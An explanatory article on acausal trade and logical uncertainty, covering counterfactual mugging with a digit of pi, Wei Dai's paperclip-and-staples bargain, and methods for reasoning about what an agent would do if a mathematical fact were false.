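# Acausal trade with agents in logically impossible worlds

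## Acausal trade, updateless choice and uncertainty about mathematics

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot interact, in which each acts for the other because it expects the other to do likewise. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, and most of the writing about it consists of forum posts and papers from 2009 onwards. In the usual examples, both partners exist but distance or circumstance prevents them from exchanging messages or payments. Some decision theorists have also considered a partner who would exist, or would have anything to offer, only if some mathematical fact were different. Until the agent works out that fact, it does not know whether the partner is real, and the calculation may show that the partner belongs to a logically impossible world. Whether the agent should make such a deal,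 and keep it after learning the answer, depends on how early it fixes its choices and what probabilities it can sensibly assign to mathematical statements it has not checked.

### Trade without contact

An ordinary case is the game that Hofstadter (1985) offered by letter to twenty friends. It was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each friend was to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would be their move against each of the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D. Anyone who sent D would get at least as much as anyone else. The players could not consult one another.

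A player who considers only the effects of its own letter will send D, since the other nineteen letters do not depend on it. If all twenty reason that way, each gets $19. Hofstadter's alternative, which he named superrationality, starts from the premise that people who think about the same problem in the same way tend to reach the same answer. Each player therefore compares the $57 it gets if everyone sends C with the $19 it gets if everyone sends D, and sends C, expecting the others to do the same.

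LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this literature appeared, has an entry on acausal trade that extends the idea to agents who do not resemble one another. The partners may have different goals, and neither needs to be certain that the other exists. Suppose one agent values time and the other space, and each may find itself in surroundings rich in the resource that is more useful to the other. Both can expect to gain if both follow the rule of using such surroundings for the other's benefit. No court or reputation enforces this rule, so the agents must rely on prediction. Each acts for the other only as far as it expects the other to do the same, and an agent that plans to back out at the last moment must allow for its partner predicting that too. This deters cheating only to the extent that the predictions are accurate, and an agent loses nothing by backing out on a partner who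 guesses at random.

It also matters whether the partners can ever meet. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, compared a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself in the next room with the same game against a copy in the next universe. He reserved the phrase "fully acausal" for the game across universes, because copies in neighbouring rooms will meet after they have chosen. An earlier post of his, *Acausal trade*, modelled the partners as agents in separate rooms, each of whom exists with some probability and can give up a little of its own goal to serve another's. The model deliberately assumed that an agent that might have had other goals owes nothing to the agent it might have been. Armstrong warned that dropping this restriction could radically change the nature of the trade. Deals across mathematical possibilities drop it, because one of the two partners is only an agent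 that might have existed.

### Deciding before and after the toss

The simplest problem involving a counterfactual comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that reliably predicts what an agent would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you that the coin has landed tails.

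| If Omega asks, you | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950. After the coin lands tails, only the tails column applies, so paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

Nesov designed the game to rule out the easy reasons for paying. You get no advance notice, so you can't sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refuse Omega, which would make paying the cheaper choice. You also won't meet Omega again. A postscript adds that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in all but a negligible share of the branches of a many-worlds universe, so paying the $100 gains nothing for anyone who exists, including other versions of you.

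The two verdicts come from two ways of choosing. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it might face; "pay if Omega asks" is part of one. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from a fixed earlier viewpoint and then follows it. An updateful agent chooses, at each moment, the act that looks best given all it now knows. Let P(w) be the probability of world w from the earlier viewpoint, and U(w, π) the payoff in that world to an agent with policy π. The updateless agent picks the π that maximises the sum of P(w) × U(w, π) over all worlds. The updateful agent, having observed o, replaces P(w) with P(w | o) and picks the act with the highest expected payoff. In Nesov's problem, the two agents disagree only because P(heads) is one half and P(heads | tails) is zero.

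According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent would refuse to pay under either of two standard theories, causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, and evidential decision theory, which counts whatever the act is evidence for. An agent following updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai put forward in 2009, would pay. Lay opinion depends on how the problem is described. LessWrong's entry on the problem reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that most people say yes when Omega is a regular part of the environment and often asks such questions. Repetition changes the problem, however, because paying today may then improve the payer's prospects in the next round, and a causal decision theorist can approve of paying for that reason.

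The best reason to pay in the one-off case is that an updateful agent, which would refuse, lacks reflective consistency, the property of not wanting to replace one's own way of deciding. If it thinks about such games beforehand, it will see that it is going to refuse, that refusers forgo $4,950 on average, and that it would gain by turning itself into a payer. The opposing argument is that the agent already knows how the toss came out, so the odds that were right before the toss no longer apply.

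Updateless choice also depends on the probabilities assigned from the earlier viewpoint. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose that you will meet No-mega with probability p, and otherwise Omega with its coin. The expected value of paying is then $4,950 × (1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only while p is below about one third. Once Omega has appeared, an updateful agent no longer considers No-mega, while an updateless agent still decides using p.

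The conflict can arise without a supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, under a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is Low, her best choice at that moment is to show it, since Bob will say zero and she will lose nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses a full dollar on each High card and 50 cents on average. If she hides every card, Bob says one half each time and she loses 25 cents. Before the deal, Alice would therefore like to commit to hiding, even though the commitment costs her 25 cents whenever the card is Low.

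Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an agent choosing from the earlier viewpoint has to foresee every situation it might face. There are many more policies than acts. With two possible acts and ten possible observations, for example, there are 1,024 policies. The task becomes harder when the agent must foresee the results of its own thinking as well.

### A bet on a distant digit

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the theory of personal probability, noticed that the theory is too demanding. Someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi can comply with it only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage thought some departures from the theory were inevitable and a few of them laudable. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty is entirely general, because it applies to everything that follows logically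 from what a person already knows. The problem has stayed open, and *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), a set of conference slides, starts from Savage's gambler and proposes to measure how far such a person's bets depart from the theory.

As Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the demand follows from the ordinary axioms of probability. A tautology has probability 1, equivalent statements have the same probability, and the probability of any statement A equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". If the axioms of arithmetic are taken as certain, every statement provable from them is equivalent to a tautology and must have probability 1. Anyone with enough time can compute a given digit of pi, so either "this digit is odd" or "this digit is even" is provable. The provable statement must have probability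 1 and the other 0, so neither can have probability one half.

A reasoner that meets this standard has logical omniscience, which means it knows every consequence of its beliefs. Any other reasoner has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already accepts but that it has not yet worked out. A reasoner can have this uncertainty even if it knows everything about the physical world. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has the exact mathematical description of its universe but still does not know most of what the description implies.

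Yuan's example is the digit of pi in position 10^100, which nobody can compute. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. Since five of the ten values are odd, they would also give a probability of about 1/2 that the digit is odd.

That number is a sensible description of the bettor's position, since the bettor knows of nothing that favours odd over even. Any other price would also do badly over many bets. Suppose someone paid 60 cents for each ticket worth a dollar if a certain distant digit is odd, and did so for thousands of digits. They would lose about 10 cents a ticket if half the digits were odd, as very nearly half are in the stretches that people have computed. Yuan reports a similar theorem about logical inductors, which are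 algorithms that give probabilities to mathematical sentences and improve them over time. The probability they give to each possible value of a very distant digit settles near 1/10, since otherwise a simple betting strategy could keep taking money from them.

Someone who has already computed the digit can beat the 50% bettor every time. In the classical theory, such a guaranteed loss shows that the bettor's beliefs are irrational. Demski and Garrabrant answer that only a reasoner who knew all the consequences of its beliefs could be safe from every such opponent. They mention a weaker standard, which requires safety only from opponents whose bets rest on quick computations. Savage's gambler can meet that standard without computing the digit.

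Probabilities of this kind change with thought much as ordinary ones change with observation. A mathematician who wants to know whether a very large number N is prime, and has tried no divisors, can start with a probability of 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for numbers near 10^100. If the mathematician then checks the last digit and finds that it is even or 5, the probability falls to zero. This change comes from a little more arithmetic, not from new observations of the world.

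### From the coin to the calculation

The parity of a distant digit can therefore stand in for a coin. A logical coin is a mathematical fact used in this way, one that the predictor has worked out and the agent has not. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. It adds that it would have given you $10,000 if the digit had been odd, provided that you would have paid if it were even. The expected value of paying is still $4,950 for someone who has not computed the digit, but it is −$100 for someone who knows that the digit is 8.

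This is a new problem only if the index is fixed. If Omega picks the position at random, the outcome depends on an ordinary chance event, because another draw would have led to an odd digit without changing any truth of arithmetic. With a logical coin, the alternative is that the 10,000th digit itself is odd.

A logically impossible world is a supposed world in which some mathematical or logical truth is false. The heads world in Nesov's first problem is logically possible, even with a deterministic coin, because one can describe without contradiction a history that began a little differently and ended in heads. One cannot do this for a world in which the 10,000th digit of pi is 7 if pi and arithmetic keep their meanings. The usual calculation still yields 8, which contradicts the supposed 7, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including both "Omega pays" and "Omega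 does not pay". Demski and Garrabrant call a statement about what would happen if a mathematical or logical truth were false a counterlogical, and observe that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning cannot handle such statements.

Nesov thought it was a mistake to contrast the coin with the digit, and listed among false intuitions the belief that a coin "could land either way" while a logical truth could not. On his view, the agent considers the alternative in both cases by replacing one piece of its knowledge and seeing what it would then do. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* first said that there are no worlds with a different pi, then allowed that some nearly consistent notion of one might exist, although nobody yet knows how to construct it. Another participant answered that nobody knows how to construct worlds with different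 physics either, and that a vague idea of how one's observations could fit a different fact may be enough, since one might have misheard which digit the question was about. That reply explains how a person can be unsure of the digit, but it doesn't provide a world in which the digit is odd, because the person who misheard still lives in a world with the ordinary pi.

The two cases also differ in what an agent can learn by thinking. It can calculate the digit, but no amount of reflection will tell it how a fair coin will fall. Remaining updateless about the coin means setting aside something the agent saw, while for the digit it means setting aside something the agent has proved. An agent that pays after tails can at least say that heads was possible when the coin was tossed. An agent that has calculated the digit knows that it was even all along, and that the probability of one half reflected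 only its own ignorance. It is an open question whether past ignorance can be a reason to hand over $100, or to honour a bargain with an agent with quite different aims who would have held power only if the digit had been odd.

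## Two bargains that turn on a digit of pi

Much of the later discussion goes back to two thought experiments. One is Nesov's 2009 digit game, which he called logical counterfactual mugging and some later authors call counterlogical mugging. The other is a bargain between two agents with unrelated goals, which Wei Dai described in 2012. In both, an agent gives something up in its own world in exchange for a benefit it would have received in a mathematically impossible one. Nesov's game has one player and a predictor who pays out according to a fixed rule, while Dai's has two players and no one to enforce their deal.

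### The mugging

A player who pays Omega loses $100 at the 10,000th digit of pi, which is even, but would win at some other positions. The 10,001st digit, for example, is 5. If Omega had used that digit, it would have given $10,000 to a player who would hand over $100 if the digit were even, and nothing to a player who would refuse. To apply this rule, Omega has to work out what the player would do if a false statement of arithmetic were true.

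A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* objected that Omega may have known the digit all along, in which case it could reliably extract money by finding an even digit first and then a victim. The answer in the thread was that Omega isn't trying to win, and that its decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit. This stipulation matters because the player's probability of one half is reasonable only if nobody chose the digit for being even or odd.

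Nesov was more confident that the digit and the coin are alike than that a person should pay. When commenters pressed him, he said that an AI acting on human preferences should pay and that a human probably should too, but that he had changed his mind a couple of times since stating the original problem.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) replaces the money with control of a universe. The parties are a paperclip maximizer, which wants only to have as many paperclips as possible, and a staples maximizer, which cares only about staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega makes a universe that can hold either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and puts the paperclip maximizer in control. If the digit is even, the universe can hold either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and the staples maximizer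 controls it. Each agent therefore controls only the universe better suited to the other's goal.

| Millionth digit | In control | If the controller keeps the universe | If the controller hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | 10^10 paperclips, no staples | 10^20 staples, no paperclips |
| Even | Staples maximizer | 10^10 staples, no paperclips | 10^20 paperclips, no staples |

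In Dai's story, the paperclip maximizer wakes up in control, and its calculator confirms that the digit is odd. A staples maximizer then arrives and asks for the universe. It argues that the paperclip maximizer, before knowing the digit, would have wanted to commit to a deal in which each gives the other control.

At even odds, the paperclip maximizer can expect 0.5 × 10^10, or 5 × 10^9, paperclips if both agents keep what they get. If both hand over control, it can expect 0.5 × 10^20, or 5 × 10^19, which is ten billion times as many. The same figures hold for the staples maximizer and its staples.

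Once the paperclip maximizer knows that the digit is odd, however, only the top row of the table applies. Keeping the universe yields 10^10 paperclips and handing it over yields none. The 10^20 paperclips that made the swap attractive are in the bottom row, which describes a universe that doesn't exist. The two agents can talk, but the staples maximizer controls nothing, so it can't offer anything in return. It would have had something to give only if the digit had been even.

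Dai left the question open, because both answers have awkward consequences. If the staples maximizer is right, agents should apparently honour deals they would have made if they hadn't known certain facts, and it is hard to say why those facts shouldn't include 1+1=2. If it is wrong, perhaps the paperclip maximizer should also have refused the swap before it knew the digit, although the calculation in favour of swapping looked sound at the time.

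### Winners and losers

A commenter on Dai's post treated the bargain as a logical lottery, in which the agent that ends up in control is the winner and the other is the loser. Only the winner can choose whether to cooperate by handing over the universe or defect by keeping it. Before the digit is known, each agent has to consider what it would do as the winner and what the other would do if it won. At even odds, the paperclip maximizer's expected number of paperclips is as follows.

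| Paperclip maximizer's policy | If the staples maximizer would hand over | If the staples maximizer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 5 × 10^19 | 0 |
| Keep | 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^9 |

The paperclip maximizer expects 5 × 10^9 more paperclips from keeping the universe than from handing it over, whatever the staples maximizer does. But if both keep it, each gets one ten-billionth of what it would have got if both had handed it over. As the commenter observed, this is a full Prisoner's Dilemma. The temptation to defect is unusually small, since keeping the universe when the other party would hand it over raises the expected total by only one part in ten billion.

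Sympathy cannot help the two agents out of the dilemma. An earlier essay, *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, ruled out sympathy by making humanity's opponent a paperclip maximizer. It set billions of human lives against a couple of paperclips, so that readers would really prefer to defect while the other side cooperated. Dai's agents are just as indifferent to each other. The paperclip maximizer does not value the 10^20 staples that a swap would produce in the odd world, so its only reason to hand over control is what it expects to get in return in the even world.

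Knowing the digit removes that reason. The winner now chooses between 10^10 of what it wants and nothing, and the loser has no leverage, so the winner takes the 10^10 and the loser gets nothing. Before learning the digit, an agent that can count on a swap expects 5 × 10^19 of what it wants. The commenter found this disturbing because the knowledge seems to leave an agent worse off whichever way the digit turns out.

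Ordinary insurance is also possible only while the parties are unsure how things will turn out. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a homeowner and an insurer, who can both gain from a policy until lightning strikes the house. But a homeowner with a claim has a contract from before the storm, whereas the staples maximizer wants the paperclip maximizer to honour an agreement that they never made but would have made if they had met earlier.

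The commenter tried to justify the swap by counting four agents instead of two. The Actual winner and loser are joined by an impossible pair, the winner and loser there would have been if the digit were even. The four would choose a policy together, using only what they all know, and each would then apply it to its own situation. They would agree to swap, because the impossible pair would have calculated a different digit and so the digit is not common knowledge among the four. Under a proposal made earlier in the discussion, the two players may use the digit because both can calculate it, so the agent in control should take everything. The two proposals differ over whether the impossible pair belongs to the group that has to agree. The commenter changed sides more than once and ended up confused about the right decision. The participant who had been arguing for the swap reported being in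 a similar state.

### How much doubt the deals need

Neither Nesov nor Dai worked out how unsure an agent must be for these deals to be worthwhile, but we can calculate it from the payoffs. In the mugging, let q be the probability that the digit has the winning parity. The policy of paying has an expected value of 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, which is positive when q is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

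Let e be the probability that the digit is even. The paperclip maximizer expects (1 − e) × 10^10 paperclips if both parties keep what they get, and e × 10^20 if both hand it over. It gains from the swap when the odds of even to odd, e/(1 − e), are above 10^−10. The staples maximizer expects e × 10^10 staples without the swap and (1 − e) × 10^20 with it, so it gains when the same odds are below 10^10. Both therefore want to swap when the odds are between 10^−10 and 10^10.

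The bargain can remain worthwhile under much stronger evidence about the digit than the mugging can. Suppose that, before the agents learn who controls the universe, a calculator with an error rate of one in a billion shows that the digit is odd. The paperclip maximizer would still agree to the swap, because odds of about 10^−9 are above its threshold. An agent in Nesov's game would refuse to play if a calculator with the same error rate showed that the digit was even. Once the paperclip maximizer is in control, though, any remaining doubt about its arithmetic doesn't help the staples maximizer. If the paperclip maximizer really controls the universe, it loses 10^10 paperclips by giving the universe away, even if both Omega and the calculator were wrong.

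The wide range also depends on the assumption that 10^20 paperclips are worth ten billion times as much as 10^10. If both agents instead value their goods by the square root of their number, the larger amount is worth only 100,000 times as much as the smaller, and the range shrinks to odds between 10^−5 and 10^5. If both use a logarithmic scale on which having none counts as zero, the larger amount is worth only about twice as much, and the probability of an even digit has to lie between about one third and two thirds.

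### A partner instead of a predictor

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev treated Dai's bargain as equivalent to a variant of the mugging. He argued that an agent writing a successor would want it to pay in either case. The payoffs are alike, since in both an agent accepts a loss in one mathematical case for a larger gain in the other. But the mugging problem specifies that Omega will pay anyone who would have paid, whereas in the bargain another agent has to decide to give up something it wants to keep, and it will do so only if it expects the same in return.

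The distinction came up in the comments on Slepnev's post. One participant complained that the logical mugging is not well defined until someone explains how Omega determines what you would do if a false statement were true. Dai thought this difficulty did not affect his bargain. When asked why, given that the staples maximizer must also judge what you would do in a world that cannot exist, he answered that its judgement is "part of the solution, not part of the problem specification". His problem can indeed be stated without explaining how that judgement is made, but to solve it the two agents must make the same kind of judgement that Omega makes in the mugging.

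A deal can depend on an unknown mathematical fact without trouble when someone can enforce it. Forethought imagines two mathematicians, Ava and Ben, whose research depends on the same unproved conjecture, Ava's on its being true and Ben's on its being false. They agree that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other, with a trusted friend as arbiter. As in Dai's bargain, one outcome is logically impossible from the start, but Ava and Ben both exist whatever the answer is, and their friend can hold the winner to the agreement.

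Without an arbiter, the agents themselves need compatible odds on the digit, a way to foresee each other's choice, and something that each can give. Their odds can differ, but both must fall within the range where the swap is worthwhile, and neither agent can have looked at the answer first. A staples maximizer that already knew the digit was odd would readily propose a swap, since it could only gain.

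The odds also depend on how the digit was chosen. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, one participant imagined an Omega that rewards you if the 10^10th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. It chose those numbers because people have ten fingers, and it decided whether to reward or punish you from the alphabetical positions of the letters in those two words. Another replied that, if he could verify that nothing else had influenced the choice, he would assign the outcome a probability of 0.3, even if the question were about the tenth digit. The first participant accepted this, because nobody could use such a procedure to pump money out of a player. Paying can also be the better policy when some offers are dishonest. If some offers of Nesov's game come from swindlers who look only for even digits, and the rest are fair, the threshold of 1/101 implies that a player should still pay as long as swindlers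 make fewer than about 98% of the offers.

Foreseeing the other agent's choice is harder. A commenter on Dai's post would consider handing over control only if sure that the staples maximizer would do the same with the positions reversed. That assurance might come from similarity. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a bargaining model of agents with different values in causally disconnected parts of a large universe, where an agent's own cooperation is evidence that similar agents cooperate too. In Dai's bargain, even very weak evidence could be enough. Let d be the probability that the staples maximizer would hand over control if the paperclip maximizer would, minus the probability that it would if the paperclip maximizer would not. At even odds, handing over is the better policy whenever d is above 10^−10. The corresponding threshold for Omega's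 prediction in the mugging is 1/100.

Even a connection this small needs some basis. Treutlein's agents exist somewhere, so how similar they are is an ordinary question of fact. But the staples maximizer that would have to reciprocate exists only if a false statement about pi is true, and no record of its past behaviour could show what it would do.

The commenter who insisted on reciprocity also noticed that Omega and the spoken offer seem unnecessary if the two agents use the same decision procedure. The paperclip maximizer should then give up control as soon as it learns, even from cosmology, that its universe is better for staples. The commenter found this conclusion counterintuitive, but attributed that reaction to experience with humans, who can rarely be sure that they share a way of deciding.

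Each agent must also have something to give, and in Dai's bargain it does, because the winner will hold resources that are worth more to the loser. This fails if their goals are directly opposed. A commenter on Slepnev's post described an agent that wants to maximize the number of paperclips minus the number of staples, facing one that wants to maximize staples minus paperclips. Every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. At even odds, each expects zero with or without the swap, so neither gains from it.

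If their goals are compatible, the agents must still agree on terms, because the winner could hand over only part of its universe. Suppose the paperclip maximizer would give up a fraction a of an odd universe and the staples maximizer a fraction b of an even one. If the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, both gain as long as a/b lies between 10^−10 and 10^10. Each would like to give little and receive much, and they cannot negotiate the ratio in advance. A full swap has the advantage of symmetry, but real cases are seldom so simple. For this reason, Treutlein's model also covers the choice of a compromise between parties who are unsure of each other's values and circumstances.

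### Two people building an AI

In Dai's practical example, two people are building an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They don't know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will serve each person's aims, which Dai counts as logical facts. One option is to give the AI a weighted average of their utility functions, the numerical scores that represent what each person wants. But the weights they choose now will probably look wrong once they know the actual trade-offs between their aims. Another option is to program in both functions separately and let the AI set the weights later, using a formal rule for fair bargains. Dai also asks whether the two should follow the staples maximizer's reasoning and bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

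We can compare the first two options using the numbers from his thought experiment. Suppose that one person wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and the AI will control whichever universe Omega makes. If they tell it to maximise the total number of paperclips and staples, it will make staples if the digit is odd and paperclips if it is even. This is the swap, and each person can expect 5 × 10^19 of what they want. If the AI instead waits to learn the digit and then applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, it will give each person half of the universe either way (assuming that both get nothing if they fail to agree). Each can then expect about 2.5 × 10^19, or half as much.

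But the fixed weights do better only because the two people's ignorance is symmetrical. If it turned out that the universe favours staples whatever the digit, the AI with fixed weights would make no paperclips, while the AI that waited would still give the paperclip enthusiast half of what the universe could provide. A commenter suggested that, for the same reason, a single person with conflicting values should perhaps keep them separate until the relevant facts are clearer. Another agreed that this is the safe default when it has little downside, because it preserves information that may turn out to matter.

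Forethought illustrates how much can be lost by waiting with the example of two great powers competing for control of future resources. The winner will get 10,000 units and the loser 1, and both value resources on a logarithmic scale. At even odds, the gamble is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. The surplus from a deal, meaning what remains after each side gets enough to match its gamble, is 9,800 units at even odds but only 879 if one side has a 99% chance of winning. Forethought takes most seriously the objection that people may commit before they are wise enough, and later regret their reasoning as well as the result. It suggests limiting how much anyone can stake and adding clauses that cancel a deal if a later review finds it was badly conceived.

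Dai's two builders are in a better position than his two maximizers because both builders will exist however the facts turn out, and they can write the agreement into the AI before they learn those facts. The same problem arises, though, if one of them has already worked out that the AI will serve her aims far better than his. He can then ask her to accept the terms they would have chosen before she knew, but like the staples maximizer, he is appealing to an agreement they never made.

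## Working out what an agent would do if a theorem were false

Both bargains depend on judging what an agent would do if a false statement about pi were true. The mugging uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. If Omega simply predicts the player's behaviour, it will predict what the player does on finding an odd digit, because the player's calculation will show one. A player could exploit this by giving $100 if the digit is odd and refusing if it is even. If the digit is odd, Omega would predict a gift and pay out $10,000, and if it is even, the player would keep the $100. The game tests the player's willingness to pay only if Omega asks the counterlogical question of what the player would do if the 10,001st digit were even.

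### Why logic alone gives no answer

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction in a few steps. Suppose that the 10,001st digit is even. Calculation shows that it is odd, so either the digit is odd or the player pays, since "A or B" holds whenever A does. But we supposed that the digit is even, so it is not odd, and therefore the player pays. The same steps with "refuses" in place of "pays" prove that the player refuses. Both "if the digit is even, the player pays" and "if the digit is even, the player refuses" are therefore theorems, and they hold for every player.

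*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows how an "if" statement that is true only because its condition is false can mislead a decision procedure. The paper describes an idealised, proof-based form of updateless decision theory. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the available policies. It selects the first policy for which Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that following the policy leads to that outcome. Suppose someone uses it to find the best policy for a program that can only output Low, in a setting where High, Medium and Low earn 3, 2 and 1. The axioms prove that the program does not output Medium, so they also prove that if it outputs Medium, it earns 3. If the search considers Medium before High, it will recommend Medium.

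The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choices. If the axioms proved that the procedure would never select a certain policy, it would conclude that the policy led to the best outcome and select it, contradicting the proof. So no such proof exists as long as the axioms are consistent. But this doesn't help with a digit of pi, because there is a proof that the digit is odd whatever the agent chooses.

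Omega can't get an answer from ordinary conditional probability either. The probability that the player pays given an even digit is the probability of both divided by the probability of an even digit. Omega has calculated that the digit is odd, so it gives an even digit probability zero, and the ratio is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein had the same problem when they considered the acts that a deterministic agent will not take. They wanted to know which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm's output were different from its actual output, and how that failure would affect other algorithms. They had no satisfactory theory and were not sure that the questions were meaningful.

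### Editing the player's program

Nesov proposed a method in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* that avoids deriving anything from a false premise. Suppose that the player is a program containing a procedure, Pi(n), which calculates the nth digit of pi, and that its strategy is the exploitative one described above:

`if(Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100")`

When n is 10,001, the test in brackets comes out true and the program gives $100. Omega does not use this result. It replaces the whole expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)) with "false", the opposite of its real value, and runs the edited program:

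`if(false) then Give("$100")`

The edited program gives nothing, so Omega does not pay. Applied to four simple strategies, the method has these results.

| Strategy | Unedited program at the 10,001st digit | Edited program | Does Omega pay $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give if the digit is odd | Gives | Refuses | No |
| Give if the digit is even | Refuses | Gives | Yes |
| Always give | Gives | Gives | Yes |
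| Never give | Refuses | Refuses | No |

These are the right verdicts for the game, and Omega reaches them without contradicting itself. A commenter asked what Omega would do with a program that gives $100 if a contradiction is provable. Nesov replied that the edit introduces no contradictions. It replaces the calculation of pi with a value, without changing what the calculation itself would produce, and the result is "perfectly good code, just different from the original". The edit therefore wouldn't cause the commenter's program to pay.

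Nesov had this replacement in mind when he compared the digit to a coin, but he noted one difference. In a program for the original mugging, the coin would be a single explicit variable that Omega could switch from "heads" to "tails". The digit's parity has to be calculated, and a program might do that calculation without any single expression that represents it.

Many programs would be hard to edit for this reason. One could multiply pi by 10^10,001, drop everything after the decimal point and check whether the result is odd, which gives the parity of the right digit without isolating it. Another could calculate the digit by two different formulas and refuse to pay if the results differed. If Omega edited only one result, it would record a refusal, even though the program might well pay whenever both results were the same even digit. Omega must also decide what to replace. If it replaces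 the test for oddness, the program still has a 5 stored as the digit. If it replaces the digit, it has to choose among 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a player could treat these differently.

Nesov answered that the question itself determines what to edit. Someone who asks what you will do if the digit is even is asking about the part of you that represents the digit's parity, however your program encodes it. This explains what Omega should look for, but not how to find it. Soares and Fallenstein met a similar difficulty when they tried to represent an agent's algorithm as a single point in a diagram of the world, so that one could change its output and trace the consequences. They asked how such a method would recognise the same algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscured code. They also wanted the diagram to cover harder cases than exact copies, including an opponent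 that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and opponents that rely on an imperfect model of the agent, as Dai's maximizers might.

One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that there is no objective answer to what a player would do if the digit were even. Omega's answer depends on details of its own program, so Omega might pay only one of two players that always behave alike. A player who knew those details, and expected a large enough reward, would rewrite itself so that Omega's method gave the favourable answer. The commenter argued that if reflective consistency has to cover such games, no decision theory is reflectively consistent, because any agent might want to rewrite itself to suit the particular Omega it was going to meet. The same argument could instead be a reason to leave such games out of the test of reflective consistency until someone has specified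 Omega's method.

### How far the edit can reach

The same commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if the game used the 10,000th positive integer, or just the number 0, instead of the 10,000th digit of pi. If not, Nesov needed to explain what was special about pi. If so, he needed to say how anyone could compute a situation in which 0 is odd.

Nesov replied that the digit is independent of most of what an agent knows. The program gets all its information about the digit from one procedure, so Omega can vary that procedure's output and see what follows. The parity of a small number affects far more of the agent's thinking, so changing it would be hard, and how to do it would not be at all obvious. He still trusted the general idea that one can change any fact in this way, while the commenter relied on the intuition that one cannot make 1 an even number.

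The commenter then gave a smaller example, asking what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Decimal long multiplication gives 38, with 8 from the units and 30 from the tens. A machine working in binary multiplies 1101 by 11 by adding 1101 to 11010, which gives 100111, or 39. It never multiplies 3 by 3, so there is no step to edit and the answer stays the same. Nesov asked "Which 3*3?", because in his view the question has an answer only for a particular system in which that fact has a particular place.

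The method is more plausible for predicting an agent than for describing an alternative arithmetic, because Omega needs to know what a certain program would do, and a program, unlike arithmetic, has parts that can be changed separately. The method works best when the agent's knowledge of the digit depends on a single part of its program, and it becomes less reliable as the agent gains more ways to check the digit.

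### An agent that checks

In the discussion of Slepnev's post, a participant complained that the mugging was not well defined for a player that verifies the digit. If the digit is odd, verification will show that it is odd, so it is undefined what the player would do after verifying that it was even. Omega could instead suppose that the player's checking procedure had malfunctioned, but the player would then have to doubt its own mental faculties.

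A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* thought that this kind of doubt was the right response. If Omega really edits a copy of the player and runs it, then a player whose calculation gives "even" may be the original, looking at an even digit, or an edited copy that Omega is running because the digit is odd. It can't tell which, so it should act as though it did not know the digit. Evaluated before either situation arises, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. The player is uncertain about its own program, which is an ordinary question of fact, so this argument does not require anyone to believe that a truth of arithmetic could have been otherwise.

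This approach requires an edit that the player cannot detect. Another participant in these discussions pointed out that a player with a reliable detector would win whichever way the digit turned out, by paying when it noticed an edit, which would earn it the $10,000, and refusing when it noticed none. The participant doubted that calculating the digit would reveal the edit, since the edit changes the result. A player with several independent methods would be harder to deceive, because Omega would have to find and alter all of them consistently.

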